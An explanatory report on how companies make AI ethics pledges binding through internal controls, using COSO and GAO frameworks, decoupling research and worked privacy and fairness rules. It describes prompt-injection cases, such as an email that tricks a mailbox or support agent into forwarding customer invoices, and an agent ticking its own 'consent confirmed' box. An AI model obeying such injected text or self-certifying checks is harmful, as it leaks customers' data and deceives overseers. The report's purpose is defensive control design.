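# Which internal controls make corporate AI ethics commitments binding at deployment time

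## What does it take for an AI ethics commitment to bind?

A corporate AI ethics commitment is a company's statement, to the public or to its own staff, that its AI will or will not do something. Companies make these commitments in AI principles, codes of conduct, privacy pledges and safety policies. A commitment can affect an AI system only through internal controls, which are the reviews, approvals, technical restrictions and records a company uses to try to ensure that its decisions are carried out. Accountants and auditors developed the theory of internal control for money and financial reports, and much of it also applies to AI.

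In this report, a commitment is binding if it makes the AI system act as promised while people are using it, even when the team running the system would prefer otherwise. Lawyers use the word differently, since a contract still binds a company that breaks it and pays damages.

Suppose a company promises not to send customer data outside the company without the customer's consent. Its support desk uses an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. This agent can read account records and send email. A stranger writes in, claims to be a customer's accountant and asks for the last twelve months of invoices. The agent finds the invoices and attaches them to a draft reply, although the customer has not consented. What, if anything, stops the agent from sending the reply?

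Arrangements like this are already in use. Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Email*, relayed reports of people who give a language model access to their whole mailbox and let it answer some messages on its own. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a list of security risks maintained by an open community of software specialists, describes a system similar to the support agent. A personal assistant only has to summarise incoming mail, but the add-on its developer picked can also send mail. An attacker then uses prompt injection, writing an email whose text tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition of the list ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency third, meaning that a system can do more than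 its job requires. The forbidden email could involve all three risks.

The model might refuse, since its developer may have trained it to protect personal data and the company may have told it to do so. But a refusal that depends on the model's judgment fails when somebody has misled the model. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advised companies to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

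### From principle to control

The standard vocabulary for such controls comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint initiative of five American accounting, auditing and finance associations. The 2013 version of its *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* defines internal control as a process through which a company's board, management and staff seek reasonable assurance that the company will meet its operations, reporting and compliance objectives.

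The framework leaves the choice of objectives to management. Its compliance category concerns laws and regulations, so a voluntary pledge becomes an objective only if management adds it. A company can have excellent controls over its invoices and none over its privacy promise because nobody listed the promise as an objective.

"Reasonable assurance" also needs careful reading, because some aims depend on events outside a company's control. COSO gives the example of an airline that wants 90% of its flights to leave on time. Weather can prevent that whatever the airline does, but servicing equipment every 500 hours of operation is largely within its control. Similarly, the company running the support desk cannot control what strangers write to it or guarantee that no message will ever mislead the model, but it can decide which tools the agent has and where it may send messages. A pledge about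 outgoing data is therefore more reliable if the company ties it to those tools and destinations than if it depends on the model's judgment.

Company documents often use "principle", "policy", "procedure" and "control" interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings. A principle states a value or an aim, such as that customers' privacy matters. (COSO uses the word differently, for its 17 requirements for a working control system.) A policy is a statement by management or the board of what people should do, though COSO accepts that it may be unwritten and implied by managers' actions. A procedure is the action that implements the policy. A control consists of a policy and a procedure together, so in COSO's usage a policy without a procedure is at most part of a control. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the American federal audit office's adaptation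 of the COSO framework, adds the narrower term "control activity" for an action that management sets up specifically to reduce a risk to an acceptable level.

At the support desk, the principle is respect for privacy. The policy is that no account record is sent without the customer's recorded consent, and the procedure is to check for that consent before sending a message. The company has a control once the email system runs this check and blocks the message if consent is missing. Wording the pledge precisely enough for such a check is a separate task.

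### When a control acts

GAO sorts control activities by timing. A preventive control keeps an unwanted event from occurring, while a detective control discovers one that has occurred, soon enough for somebody to correct it. GAO treats the correction as part of detection. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), guidance commissioned by COSO, lists corrective controls separately, which is useful because the people who find a breach are often not the ones who repair it.

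In the example, a preventive control stops the invoices from being sent. A detective control searches sent mail for account numbers each night. Corrective controls would suspend the agent's access, notify the customer and fix whatever let the message through, but they would not retrieve the email. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. A stronger reason applies to disclosed data, since the harm may be irreparable by the time anyone finds it. OWASP likewise says that logging and monitoring an agent's actions can limit the damage from excessive agency but will not prevent it.

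Controls also differ in when they apply. Deployment time covers both the release to users and the whole period in which the system is running. A release gate is a check that a model, product or update must pass before users get it. A runtime gate checks an action the agent proposes before it is executed. This distinction is older than AI agents. GAO separates controls over development and change, which keep untested systems and modifications out of use, from transaction controls, such as verifying or approving individual transactions.

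A failure at release can expose customer data even when nobody has tricked an agent. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, reported that a bad AI prompt had led the Singapore food company to expose more than 95,000 customers' email addresses, in the country's first reported AI-related data breach. The company sent its marketing emails in batches of 1,000 customers. Jungco (2026), in *Singapore’s First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails*, attributed the breach to AI-generated code that went live without adequate testing. Sending a trial batch to the company's own staff, and allowing the customer mailing only if the trial succeeded, would have been a release gate.

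Testing before release does less for the support agent. Even if it refuses a hundred fraudulent requests invented by testers, the next stranger will phrase the request in a new way. Emett and colleagues argue more generally that generative AI output is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so a control should treat it as a claim that needs validation. One of their examples combines controls set before release with checks during use. An agent that reconciles accounts may post an entry by itself only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exception. All other entries wait for a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several parties, a logged record and a check of sample entries afterwards. Without these restrictions, the check on each entry would be worth little, since a team in a hurry could lower the threshold until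 everything passed.

### What the COSO framework adds

COSO's framework divides internal control into five components. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* calls the framework the most commonly used one for evaluating controls over financial reporting, so many companies already have this structure. The guidance by Emett and colleagues, which COSO released on 23 February 2026, keeps the five components and 17 principles and tailors them to generative AI.

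The control environment is the discipline and structure that the other controls depend on. Under the guidance, a company using generative AI should have an acceptable use policy, a board that can see where the company uses the technology, and a named owner for each tool who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the outcome. At the support desk, a specific person would have to answer for what the agent sends.

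Risk assessment means identifying and analysing what could keep the company from its objectives. The guidance includes prompt injection, invented content and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy) among the risks to assess. Under the guidance, the company should also repeat the assessment before a significant change takes effect, including one made by an outside vendor, since a support agent assessed in March may be running on a different model by June.

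Control activities are the actions a company takes in response to those risks. Emett and colleagues ask for human review in proportion to the risk, and for different people to configure an AI system and approve its outputs. They treat prompts, thresholds and connections to data sources as controlled settings, with a version history and an approval for each change. This matters because editing one sentence in an agent's instructions can change its behavior as much as new code would, and in many companies nobody reviews such edits.

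Information and communication covers the facts that people need to run the other parts. The guidance recommends keeping prompts, inputs, outputs, sources and model versions. These records form the basis of an audit trail, which lets someone else reconstruct what the system did, under which rule and on whose authority. Monitoring means checking over time whether the controls still work and making sure somebody fixes those that have failed. In one of the guidance's cases, a legal team used AI to extract clauses from contracts. Quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update had worsened text recognition, and the team restored the earlier version within 24 hours.

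GAO requires all five components of internal control to operate together. This makes sense because people tend to remove a technical block after the first complaint if nobody owns or monitors it. But the components differ in how directly they prevent the forbidden email. A company can have committees, risk registers, training and dashboards for the other four components, and the invoices will still go out unless a control activity blocks them.

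The guidance's larger novelty is that it sorts uses of AI into eight capability types by what the system does, regardless of product or vendor.

| Capability type | What the system does | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Captures and interprets raw data | Pulling details out of customer support emails |
| Data transformation and integration | Cleans, standardises and combines data | Uniform product categories across online shops |
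| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Handles high-volume tasks | Matching invoices to purchase orders |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Carries out multi-step tasks with little human input | Running a reconciliation and escalating the exceptions |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Produces forecasts and draft analyses | Predicting customer demand |
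| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scans activity for anomalies | Spotting likely equipment failures in sensor data |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condenses large amounts of information | Summarising a new privacy regulation |
| Human–AI collaboration | Assists people through a chat interface | Writing code that a programmer then reviews |

The support agent belongs in several rows because it extracts details from incoming messages, retrieves account records and carries out a task from start to finish. A company that classifies it as a "chatbot" will probably give it the controls suited to human–AI collaboration, such as user training and disclaimers on unverified answers, and overlook that it takes actions. The danger also comes from combining access to records with the ability to send email, since an agent with only one of these could leak little or nothing by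 email.

One case in the guidance is close to the example. An AI assistant began suggesting draft customer emails that sometimes contained internal jargon and unpublished product plans. The company added filters and made it impossible to share a draft externally without human review. The guidance presents the case as an illustration and gives no figures on how often reviewers caught a bad draft. It also doesn't require companies to copy the remedy. Deloitte advises them to read the guidance as an extension of the 2013 framework, not as a prescriptive rulebook. A company that "follows COSO" therefore may or may not let its agent send the invoices.

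### Four tests

COSO does not provide a way to measure whether a particular promise binds a particular AI system. The rest of this reference uses four tests to judge that. They aren't taken from any standard, though each is related to ideas in the literature on control.

- The rule is specific enough to be broken. Two people who look at the same email should be able to agree whether it violated the commitment.
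- The check covers every relevant case. Security engineers have a similar idea in "complete mediation", under which, as OWASP explains it, the company validates every request that an agent makes to another system against its security policies.
- The people whom the rule constrains cannot waive it alone. An override, an authorised decision to proceed although a control has blocked the way, may be legitimate, but it should need somebody else's agreement. COSO warns that the entire system may fail if management can override controls. GAO recommends dividing key duties among different people, and concedes that this cannot rule out collusion.
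- A breach leaves evidence and has a consequence. Somebody can find out that it happened, and then something follows for the system or for the people responsible.

Suppose the company's code of conduct contains the sentence "We handle customer information responsibly and share it only where appropriate." It is hard to break, because whoever shared the invoices can argue that sharing them was appropriate. Replacing it with the exact pledge about consent would fix the vagueness but little else. Emails would still be sent without being checked against the code, the support team would still decide for itself whether the code applies to a case, and a wrongly sent attachment would still look like any other in the outbox. The code has some force over people, since a manager can discipline an employee who ignores it. An agent has no job to lose, so the sentence affects what it does only if an employee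 builds something based on that sentence.

Now suppose the company removes the agent's permission to send email. The agent can still read messages and draft replies, but the mail server refuses any attempt to send from its account, even if the model has been deceived. OWASP recommends this kind of read-only access for its mailbox assistant, and more generally recommends that the system receiving a request, not the language model, decide what an agent may do. The restriction applies only to that email account, so the invoices can still leave the company if the agent can fill in web forms or write into a ticket that another program forwards to the customer.

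Whether the support team can waive the rule depends on who administers the mail server. If the team's own engineer can quickly restore the permission, the restriction is a default setting and hardly a commitment. If a separate security group has to agree, the restriction holds even when the team wants to waive it. The server can log refused attempts and permission changes, but these logs make a difference only if someone outside the team reads them and can act on them.

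Removing the agent's permission to send email works far better than the sentence in the code, but it also blocks emails that the promise allows. The company promised only not to send data without consent, yet every customer who asks for a copy of an invoice now has to wait for an employee to send it. A company that wants the agent to send only permitted emails needs a check that can identify them, and before anyone can build that check, somebody has to decide what counts as consent.

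## Why do written principles and policies often leave deployment unchanged?

Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the policy's purpose. An example is a company whose code of conduct promises care with customer data but whose support agent sends the invoices anyway. Theorists described decoupling in schools and hospitals decades before companies wrote AI principles.

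### Policies written for an audience

In the best-known explanation, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that many organisations have departments, programmes and policies because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as part of a proper organisation. Earlier theorists mostly assumed that organisations set these up to help coordinate their work. An organisation that adopts them appears responsible, finds it easier to raise money and can better answer a charge of negligence, whether or not its work improves.

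A general rule often fits particular jobs badly, and following it takes time. An organisation would damage its standing by refusing the rule, admitting that it ignores it or promising to reform, so it keeps the rule on paper without making the work follow it. Managers delegate the work to professionals, rarely inspect it, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore cure rates. This can last without anyone lying, because staff and outsiders assume in good faith that the structure works and tactfully overlook signs that it doesn't.

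Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that decoupling should be easiest where outsiders cannot judge the output, though they offered illustrations rather than measurements. They contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, whom it is much harder to prove defective. A promise that "our AI treats customers fairly" is similarly hard to judge. It is easier to check a promise that no account record leaves the company without the customer's consent, because anyone who can see the outbox and the consent records can verify a given message.

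Companies also write policies with courts and regulators in mind. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. They created grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that such structures became symbols of compliance inside organisations and later influenced what judges regarded as compliance. Scholars use the term symbolic compliance for cases where a company adopts the structures the law seems to expect but the conduct the law addresses stays much the same.

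This can decide court cases. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* analyses a representative sample of federal court opinions on employment discrimination from the 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges took the mere presence of these structures as a sign that no discrimination had occurred.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec explained why a company might want a compliance programme that doesn't work. In many fields, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance structure. The outward signs of such a structure are easy to imitate, and courts have trouble telling afterwards whether it was effective. A company that profits from breaking a rule can therefore adopt a code, a complaints procedure and a training course, and gain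 legal protection without giving up the profit. Companies that already behave well have to adopt the same measures, because being the only company without them is risky.

Krawiec gives the example of a harassment case against the supermarket chain Publix, in which the employee had complained informally to three people in management. Because the company's well-publicised policy named other channels for complaints, the court held that the employer could not be treated as knowing about the harassment. The policy affected the company's liability, but this does not show whether it affected anyone's conduct in the shop.

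### When people follow the policy and it still fails

A policy can also fail when everyone obeys it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation doesn't carry out its policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which it does but the policy achieves little of its purpose. They argued that researchers had concentrated on the first and overlooked the second, which had become more common and more important. Growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies say, whether or not those policies are effective.

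Suppose the support desk's policy requires checking the customer's consent before any invoice goes out. If nobody makes the check, that is policy–practice decoupling. Now suppose the team adds a "consent confirmed" box to every outgoing message and lets the agent tick it. Every box is ticked, so a review of the records finds full compliance, but the stranger still gets the invoices. To find the problem, somebody has to compare a sample of sent invoices with what the customers agreed to, rather than count ticks. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) proposes a similar change in research on corporate social responsibility, from studying whether companies carry out their activities to studying how those activities affect society and the environment.

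According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that monitor activities whose link to the goal is unclear tend to become more complex, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals. The support desk, for example, might respond to its leak by adding a second tick box, a form to explain the first one and an officer to collect the forms.

The gap between policy and practice isn't always deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded locally, without firmwide coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes just emerged. The remedy depends on the cause. A team that never got round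 to building the consent check needs a budget and someone responsible for the task, but if the team is hoping nobody will ask about the check, someone from outside has to ask.

### Do codes and compliance programmes change conduct?

Krawiec also reviewed the evidence on whether compliance programmes outside AI reduce misconduct. By 2003 more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies reported having some sort of ethics code, but research on their effects was sparse, with mixed results. Some studies found that codes were associated with better conduct, but many of these asked people whether they thought codes mattered, posed hypothetical dilemmas or relied on employees' accounts of their own behaviour. Many other studies found no significant relationship, and many of those had the same weaknesses.

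In one of the more careful studies, Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees of four large Canadian companies in depth. Most said that their employer's code had not changed their behaviour, and they could not give specific instances in which it had. Some had never consulted it. Schwartz concluded that codes may be able to change conduct but very rarely do. This study too relied on employees' accounts of themselves, and people may not notice that they are following a rule they absorbed years ago.

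Krawiec found only three large studies that systematically tested whether codes work when companies back them with training, monitoring and discipline, and none showed that they do. M. Cash Mathews compared the codes and enforcement mechanisms of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. Marie McKendall and two co-authors measured nearly every element of a compliance programme that federal sentencing guidelines recommended, and found no deterrent effect on violations of workplace safety law. Companies with more of these elements had more wilful and repeated violations. The researchers speculated that some companies used their programmes to hide managers' involvement or to limit liability. But a bad safety record is also a reason to build a programme, so the correlation doesn't show that the programmes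 did harm.

Diversity training had somewhat better results. Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn reviewed 20 studies, many of which found that participants became more aware of the issues. The review found little evidence that attitudes or behaviour changed, although one study of workshops on race relations reported more positive attitudes and better relations among participants. A survey of 785 human resources professionals suggested that training improved attitudes in the short term but less so later.

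Krawiec assumed that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations, and did not conclude that all compliance programmes are a sham. The article describes a genuinely committed company as having top managers dedicated to ethical conduct, a culture that reflects this and incentives that reward it. These are plausible conditions for a code to work, but they are hard to see from outside. A researcher who records only that a company has a code and a training course will group sincere programmes with cosmetic ones, which may be part of the reason the average effect looks so small.

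### What happens to policies inside AI teams

A policy affects an AI system only through the people who build and run it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of what those people do about fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar aims, which the industry calls "responsible AI". The reviewers started with 45 papers they knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new relevant papers. They included only peer-reviewed research with evidence from industry practitioners. The earliest study is from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of this kind.

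The review finds that responsible AI work has become more formal. In the earlier studies, this work usually depended on individual advocates who improvised, and some teams had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Studies published since 2023 describe specialised jobs, oversight boards, internal audits and mandatory checklists. Some leading companies wrote responsible AI criteria into their purchasing and product development, so a tool had to meet a risk threshold before deployment.

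Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners often have to test for bias or privacy problems within the product team's timetable and budget, which leaves time only for superficial checks. Leaders frequently push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have even less capacity for it than large technology companies.

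More than 100 papers find that existing policies, processes and tools are too abstract for real projects. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Bughin of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. The executives' organisations struggled to apply guidelines from major technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of AI development. In interview studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners had the same difficulty applying their own employers' policies.

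Companies can thus add formal structures while the people doing the daily work still lack time and guidance, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. However, the counts show how many papers raise a problem, not how many companies have it, and they include papers written before formal policies became common.

*Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with nine professionals working on responsible AI in Swiss organisations and two academics who advise companies, and on a workshop with 13 participants. The most frequent complaint was economic, since companies often had no dedicated budget or underestimated the time required. Responsibility was usually scattered among legal, IT and digital responsibility teams. One interviewee asked of the many principles and manifestos, "what does it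 mean in your daily work?" Another imagined being a business manager with a strong desire to see a project through, and said "I might consider ways to circumvent such checks." A binding commitment has to hold up against a manager who thinks this way. With only 11 interviews, the study cannot show how common any of these problems are.

Both reviews of practice also contain examples of means–ends decoupling. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Balayn and others in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in their software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then tried to justify their model with the ones they picked. These teams would comply with a policy to "test the model for fairness." In the Swiss study, an interviewee described people who expect to "slap on some fancy privacy enhancing technology" and be done.

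This literature offers strong evidence of what practitioners experience but weak evidence of whether a given policy changes a given system. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments. To establish a policy's effect, researchers would have to compare what similar teams release with and without it. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score or classify people. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, which the support agent uses.

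They also warn that the kind of symbolic compliance Edelman described may already be emerging in AI. Rules that demand exhaustive paperwork could make it worse. They would rather regulators asked companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

### Scoring promises from the outside

Outsiders can also look for decoupling by comparing companies' public promises with what they disclose. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on what their systems can do. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor compliance.

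Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. The average was 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, the lowest, 13%. On the security of model weights the average was just 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores reported there cannot average more than 17%.)

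These figures measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a zero whenever they found insufficient evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish such information, so a zero may mean that a company was silent, not that it broke its commitment. Silence about model weights is understandable, because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Silence is stronger evidence of a breach when a measure needs publicity to work, as with the companies' promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Such a reward will attract few reports if outsiders can't find out about it, and eight companies scored zero on this commitment.

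A good mark can also mislead. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though message encryption on its platforms hides child sexual exploitation from detection. Companies with no audio or image models got full marks on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them.

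The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

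The exercise also showed that some of the promises were vague. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and disagreed on about a quarter of them. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording. For instance, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and harm. The researchers had to invent criteria for "empower", such as whether the company gives the team adequate resources or authority to address risks. An engineer under deadline is unlikely to be able to apply a promise if two people who have studied it closely cannot agree whether a company has kept it.

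### What a written policy contributes

Still, a company would be worse off without written policies, which tell staff what it expects of them. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners in the United States and Britain first became aware of responsible AI through company policies and public debate. Some interviewees said they realised its importance only when their employer began to introduce internal policies. The review also finds that awareness often doesn't lead to knowledge or priority, but an engineer who has never heard of the privacy pledge is unlikely to build a consent check.

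A written policy also gives staff grounds to object. An engineer told to launch the support agent on Friday can point to a sentence that management approved, which is easier than defending a personal moral concern. In recent studies, practitioners describe clearer mandates and more institutional support at companies that have built policies into how they operate. Whether an objection stops the launch depends on who has the authority to stop it.

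Other controls also need a written text to start from. The mandatory checklists and risk thresholds in the review are policies turned into procedures, and how well a technical block works depends on the decision about what to block. Outside scrutiny depends on the wording too. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies because the commitments existed in writing, and each of their indicators is an excerpt from that text.

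The more encouraging studies in the review suggest when a policy changes daily work. Fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where the organisation helped them learn and adopt the tools. Some practitioners kept up the laborious documentation of their models because its quality counted towards their performance targets. In other companies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. These are mostly practitioners' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what helped people do the work than of how much safer the systems became. But they agree with Krawiec's description of sincere programmes on one point, that incentives matter. Deng and colleagues recommend making responsible AI part of existing product reviews, evaluations and launch gates, because a team under pressure easily drops work that is separate from them. For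 the support desk, this would mean that the agent cannot go live until it passes the consent check, and that a wrongly sent invoice counts against the team's targets just as a slow reply does.

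## Can a principle be turned into a rule that can be checked?

To turn the privacy pledge into a consent check, someone has to decide which data the check covers, how a mail server will check for consent, and what happens when a court demands the invoices. Turning a principle into a rule takes six steps. The company starts with the principle, names the outcome it prohibits, picks an observable sign of that outcome, sets a threshold, lists the exceptions, and appoints a person to decide unclear cases. Each step makes the commitment easier to check, but most also remove part of its original meaning.

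### The customer-data pledge, step by step

The pledge covers only part of the principle of respecting customers' privacy. An employee who looks up a neighbour's account out of curiosity doesn't break the pledge, because they send nothing outside the company.

The rule prohibits an account record from reaching an outsider without the customer's agreement. "Account record" is narrower than "customer data", but software can recognise an invoice or an account number. The narrower term doesn't cover what the agent reveals in its own words, such as telling an outsider that the customer's bill doubled in March.

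The third step is to find an observable sign. A mail server can check a consent register for an entry that gives the customer, the recipient's address, the type of record and the date, but it cannot observe whether the customer agreed. A customer who withdrew consent by phone this morning may still be in the register, and one who agreed by letter may be missing from it. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, points out that rules for agents often look mechanical because they name fields such as "customer_consent_logged". Software can check the field's value, but it cannot verify that the customer consented. Rhodes also wants such checks to read only fields that the agent cannot write, which would rule out a consent box that the agent ticks itself.

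The next step is to set the threshold, which here is how long an entry stays valid. If entries are valid for twelve months, an accountant whom the customer dismissed last week can still get the invoices, while the server turns away a trusted one whose entry is thirteen months old. Any fixed period is a compromise because people renew or withdraw consent over days or weeks, while an agent decides in fractions of a second, a difference that Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*.

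Exceptions are easy to forget because people take the obvious ones for granted. Calinescu and colleagues show this with a prototype care robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The principle was autonomy, and the observable sign was whether the user assents to a call for help. The resulting rule required a robot that found the user on the floor to call emergency support within four minutes, but banned the call if the user did not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule banned the call when it was most needed. The revised rule applies the ban only to users who respond when spoken to, so the robot needs a way to detect a response. If a fire broke out just after the user had refused help, the ban also conflicted with a second rule, which required a call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Shortening the ban to one minute removed the conflict.

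The customer-data pledge has no exception for court orders, so a company that obeys such an order breaks the pledge unless it also publishes an exception. Outsiders can also exploit exceptions by falsely claiming that they apply. If the rule lets invoices through before an urgent tax deadline, a scammer can email a fraudulent invoice and claim that a deadline is near.

Some cases will still be unclear. For instance, a customer's widower might ask for the invoices to settle the estate. The server should hold the message until a named person, such as the privacy officer, decides. This takes time, and two officers might decide differently. If they record their reasons, later officers can follow earlier decisions.

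The finished rule might read: "The support agent may email an account record only to an address that the customer has registered for that type of record in the past twelve months. The server holds every other message that contains a record until the privacy officer decides whether to release it. It releases records under a court order only after the legal department has logged the order." In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) would also have the company name the evidence the control produces and the person accountable for it. Two people may agree that an email complied with this rule and still disagree about whether it respected the customer's privacy.

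Software can help write the code that enforces such a rule. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates written access policies into code, and 95.3% of the policies it accepted compiled. Code that compiles is well formed, but it may not capture what the policy was meant to require. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that if a rule omits a necessary condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) therefore has a person review the machine-translated rules that its checks flag before the policy is enforced.

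### One principle, two conflicting rules

Fairness is harder to turn into a rule, because two reasonable rules can contradict each other. Suppose a company promises to treat job applicants fairly and uses an AI system to select them. Two groups each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in the first group and 30 in the second. The system selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, so it picks 40 people from the first group and 24 from the second.

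One possible rule is the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb from American employment law. It requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the rates are 40% and 24%, and 24 is 60% of 40, so the system fails. Another possible rule is that qualified people should have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to. The system passes this one, since the chance is 80% in both groups.

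Adjusting the system doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose it selects a share *a* of the qualified people in the first group and a share *b* of those in the second, and still selects nobody unqualified. The selection rates are then 0.5*a* and 0.3*b*. The four-fifths test requires 0.3*b* to be at least 0.8 × 0.5*a*, so *b* must be at least a third larger than *a*. For example, if the company cut its selections from the first group from 40 to 30, it would pass the test, but a qualified person would have a 60% chance of selection in the first group and an 80% chance in the second.

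The system can pass both tests if it also selects unqualified people. If it still selected 80% of the qualified people in each group and added about 27% of the unqualified, the selection rates would be roughly 53% and 43%, which is just close enough to pass. The company would satisfy both rules by selecting about 32 unqualified people.

Which rule is better depends largely on how much the company trusts the label "qualified". If the label comes from managers who underrated the second group, giving everyone labeled qualified an equal chance will reproduce their bias, and the gap in selection rates is a useful warning. If the label is accurate, closing the gap means giving qualified people unequal chances or selecting unqualified ones. An engineer can calculate both measures, but someone with authority has to decide which rule the company will follow.

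Companies often leave that choice to local teams. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), researchers from Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH, studied the results in a corporation with more than 50 largely independent business units. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* describes the corporation's group-wide charter, whose principles included explainability, fairness and privacy. The charter formally applied to every unit, and each unit had to work out how to comply. In 2024 the corporation was still developing a central way to check whether they did.

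Some units measured fairness when they evaluated their models, while others measured only performance. The group supplied tools for assessing fairness, but teams struggled to connect them to the charter and often got no clear answer when they asked which measures mattered for their project. Consent and disclosure practices also varied between countries, partly because local expectations differ. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues relied on interviews, written answers and documents, and did not examine code or system data. Their study is good evidence that units read the same charter differently, but it can't show whether any customer was treated worse as a result.

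They propose a framework with three layers: minimum standards for the whole group, central tools and advice, and local adaptation, but they have not tested whether it works better. In the hiring example, the group would choose between the two fairness rules, and a local unit might decide which groups of applicants to compare. If each unit chose its own rule, two units could treat similar applicants differently and both report that they had kept the promise.

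### Which commitments translate well

Koch's method includes a rubric for deciding which commitments a company can enforce while an agent is running. A commitment scores high if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, if the rule is precise and needs little social or ethical judgement, and if the harm from breaking it is hard to undo. Koch applies the rubric to an agent that buys supplies. Ordering only from approved vendors scores high, and so does requiring a person's approval above €5,000, an amount chosen for illustration. Keeping the ranking of suppliers "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, and Koch leaves it to careful design, audits and human review. Koch gives reasons for the rubric but has not tested it in a working company.

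The table applies the same approach to five commitments. Even the exact rules leave something out.

| Commitment | A version that can be checked | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share records only with agreed recipients | The address is in the consent register | A thief who has taken over the accountant's mailbox |
| Stay within a spending limit | No order above €5,000 without approval | One purchase split into two orders of €3,000 |
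| Treat applicants fairly | Selection rates pass the four-fifths test | Unequal chances for qualified people |
| Respect the user's autonomy | Ask for assent before calling help | Assent from somebody who is confused or under pressure |
| Treat customers with dignity | Block a list of insults | A polite but humiliating reply |

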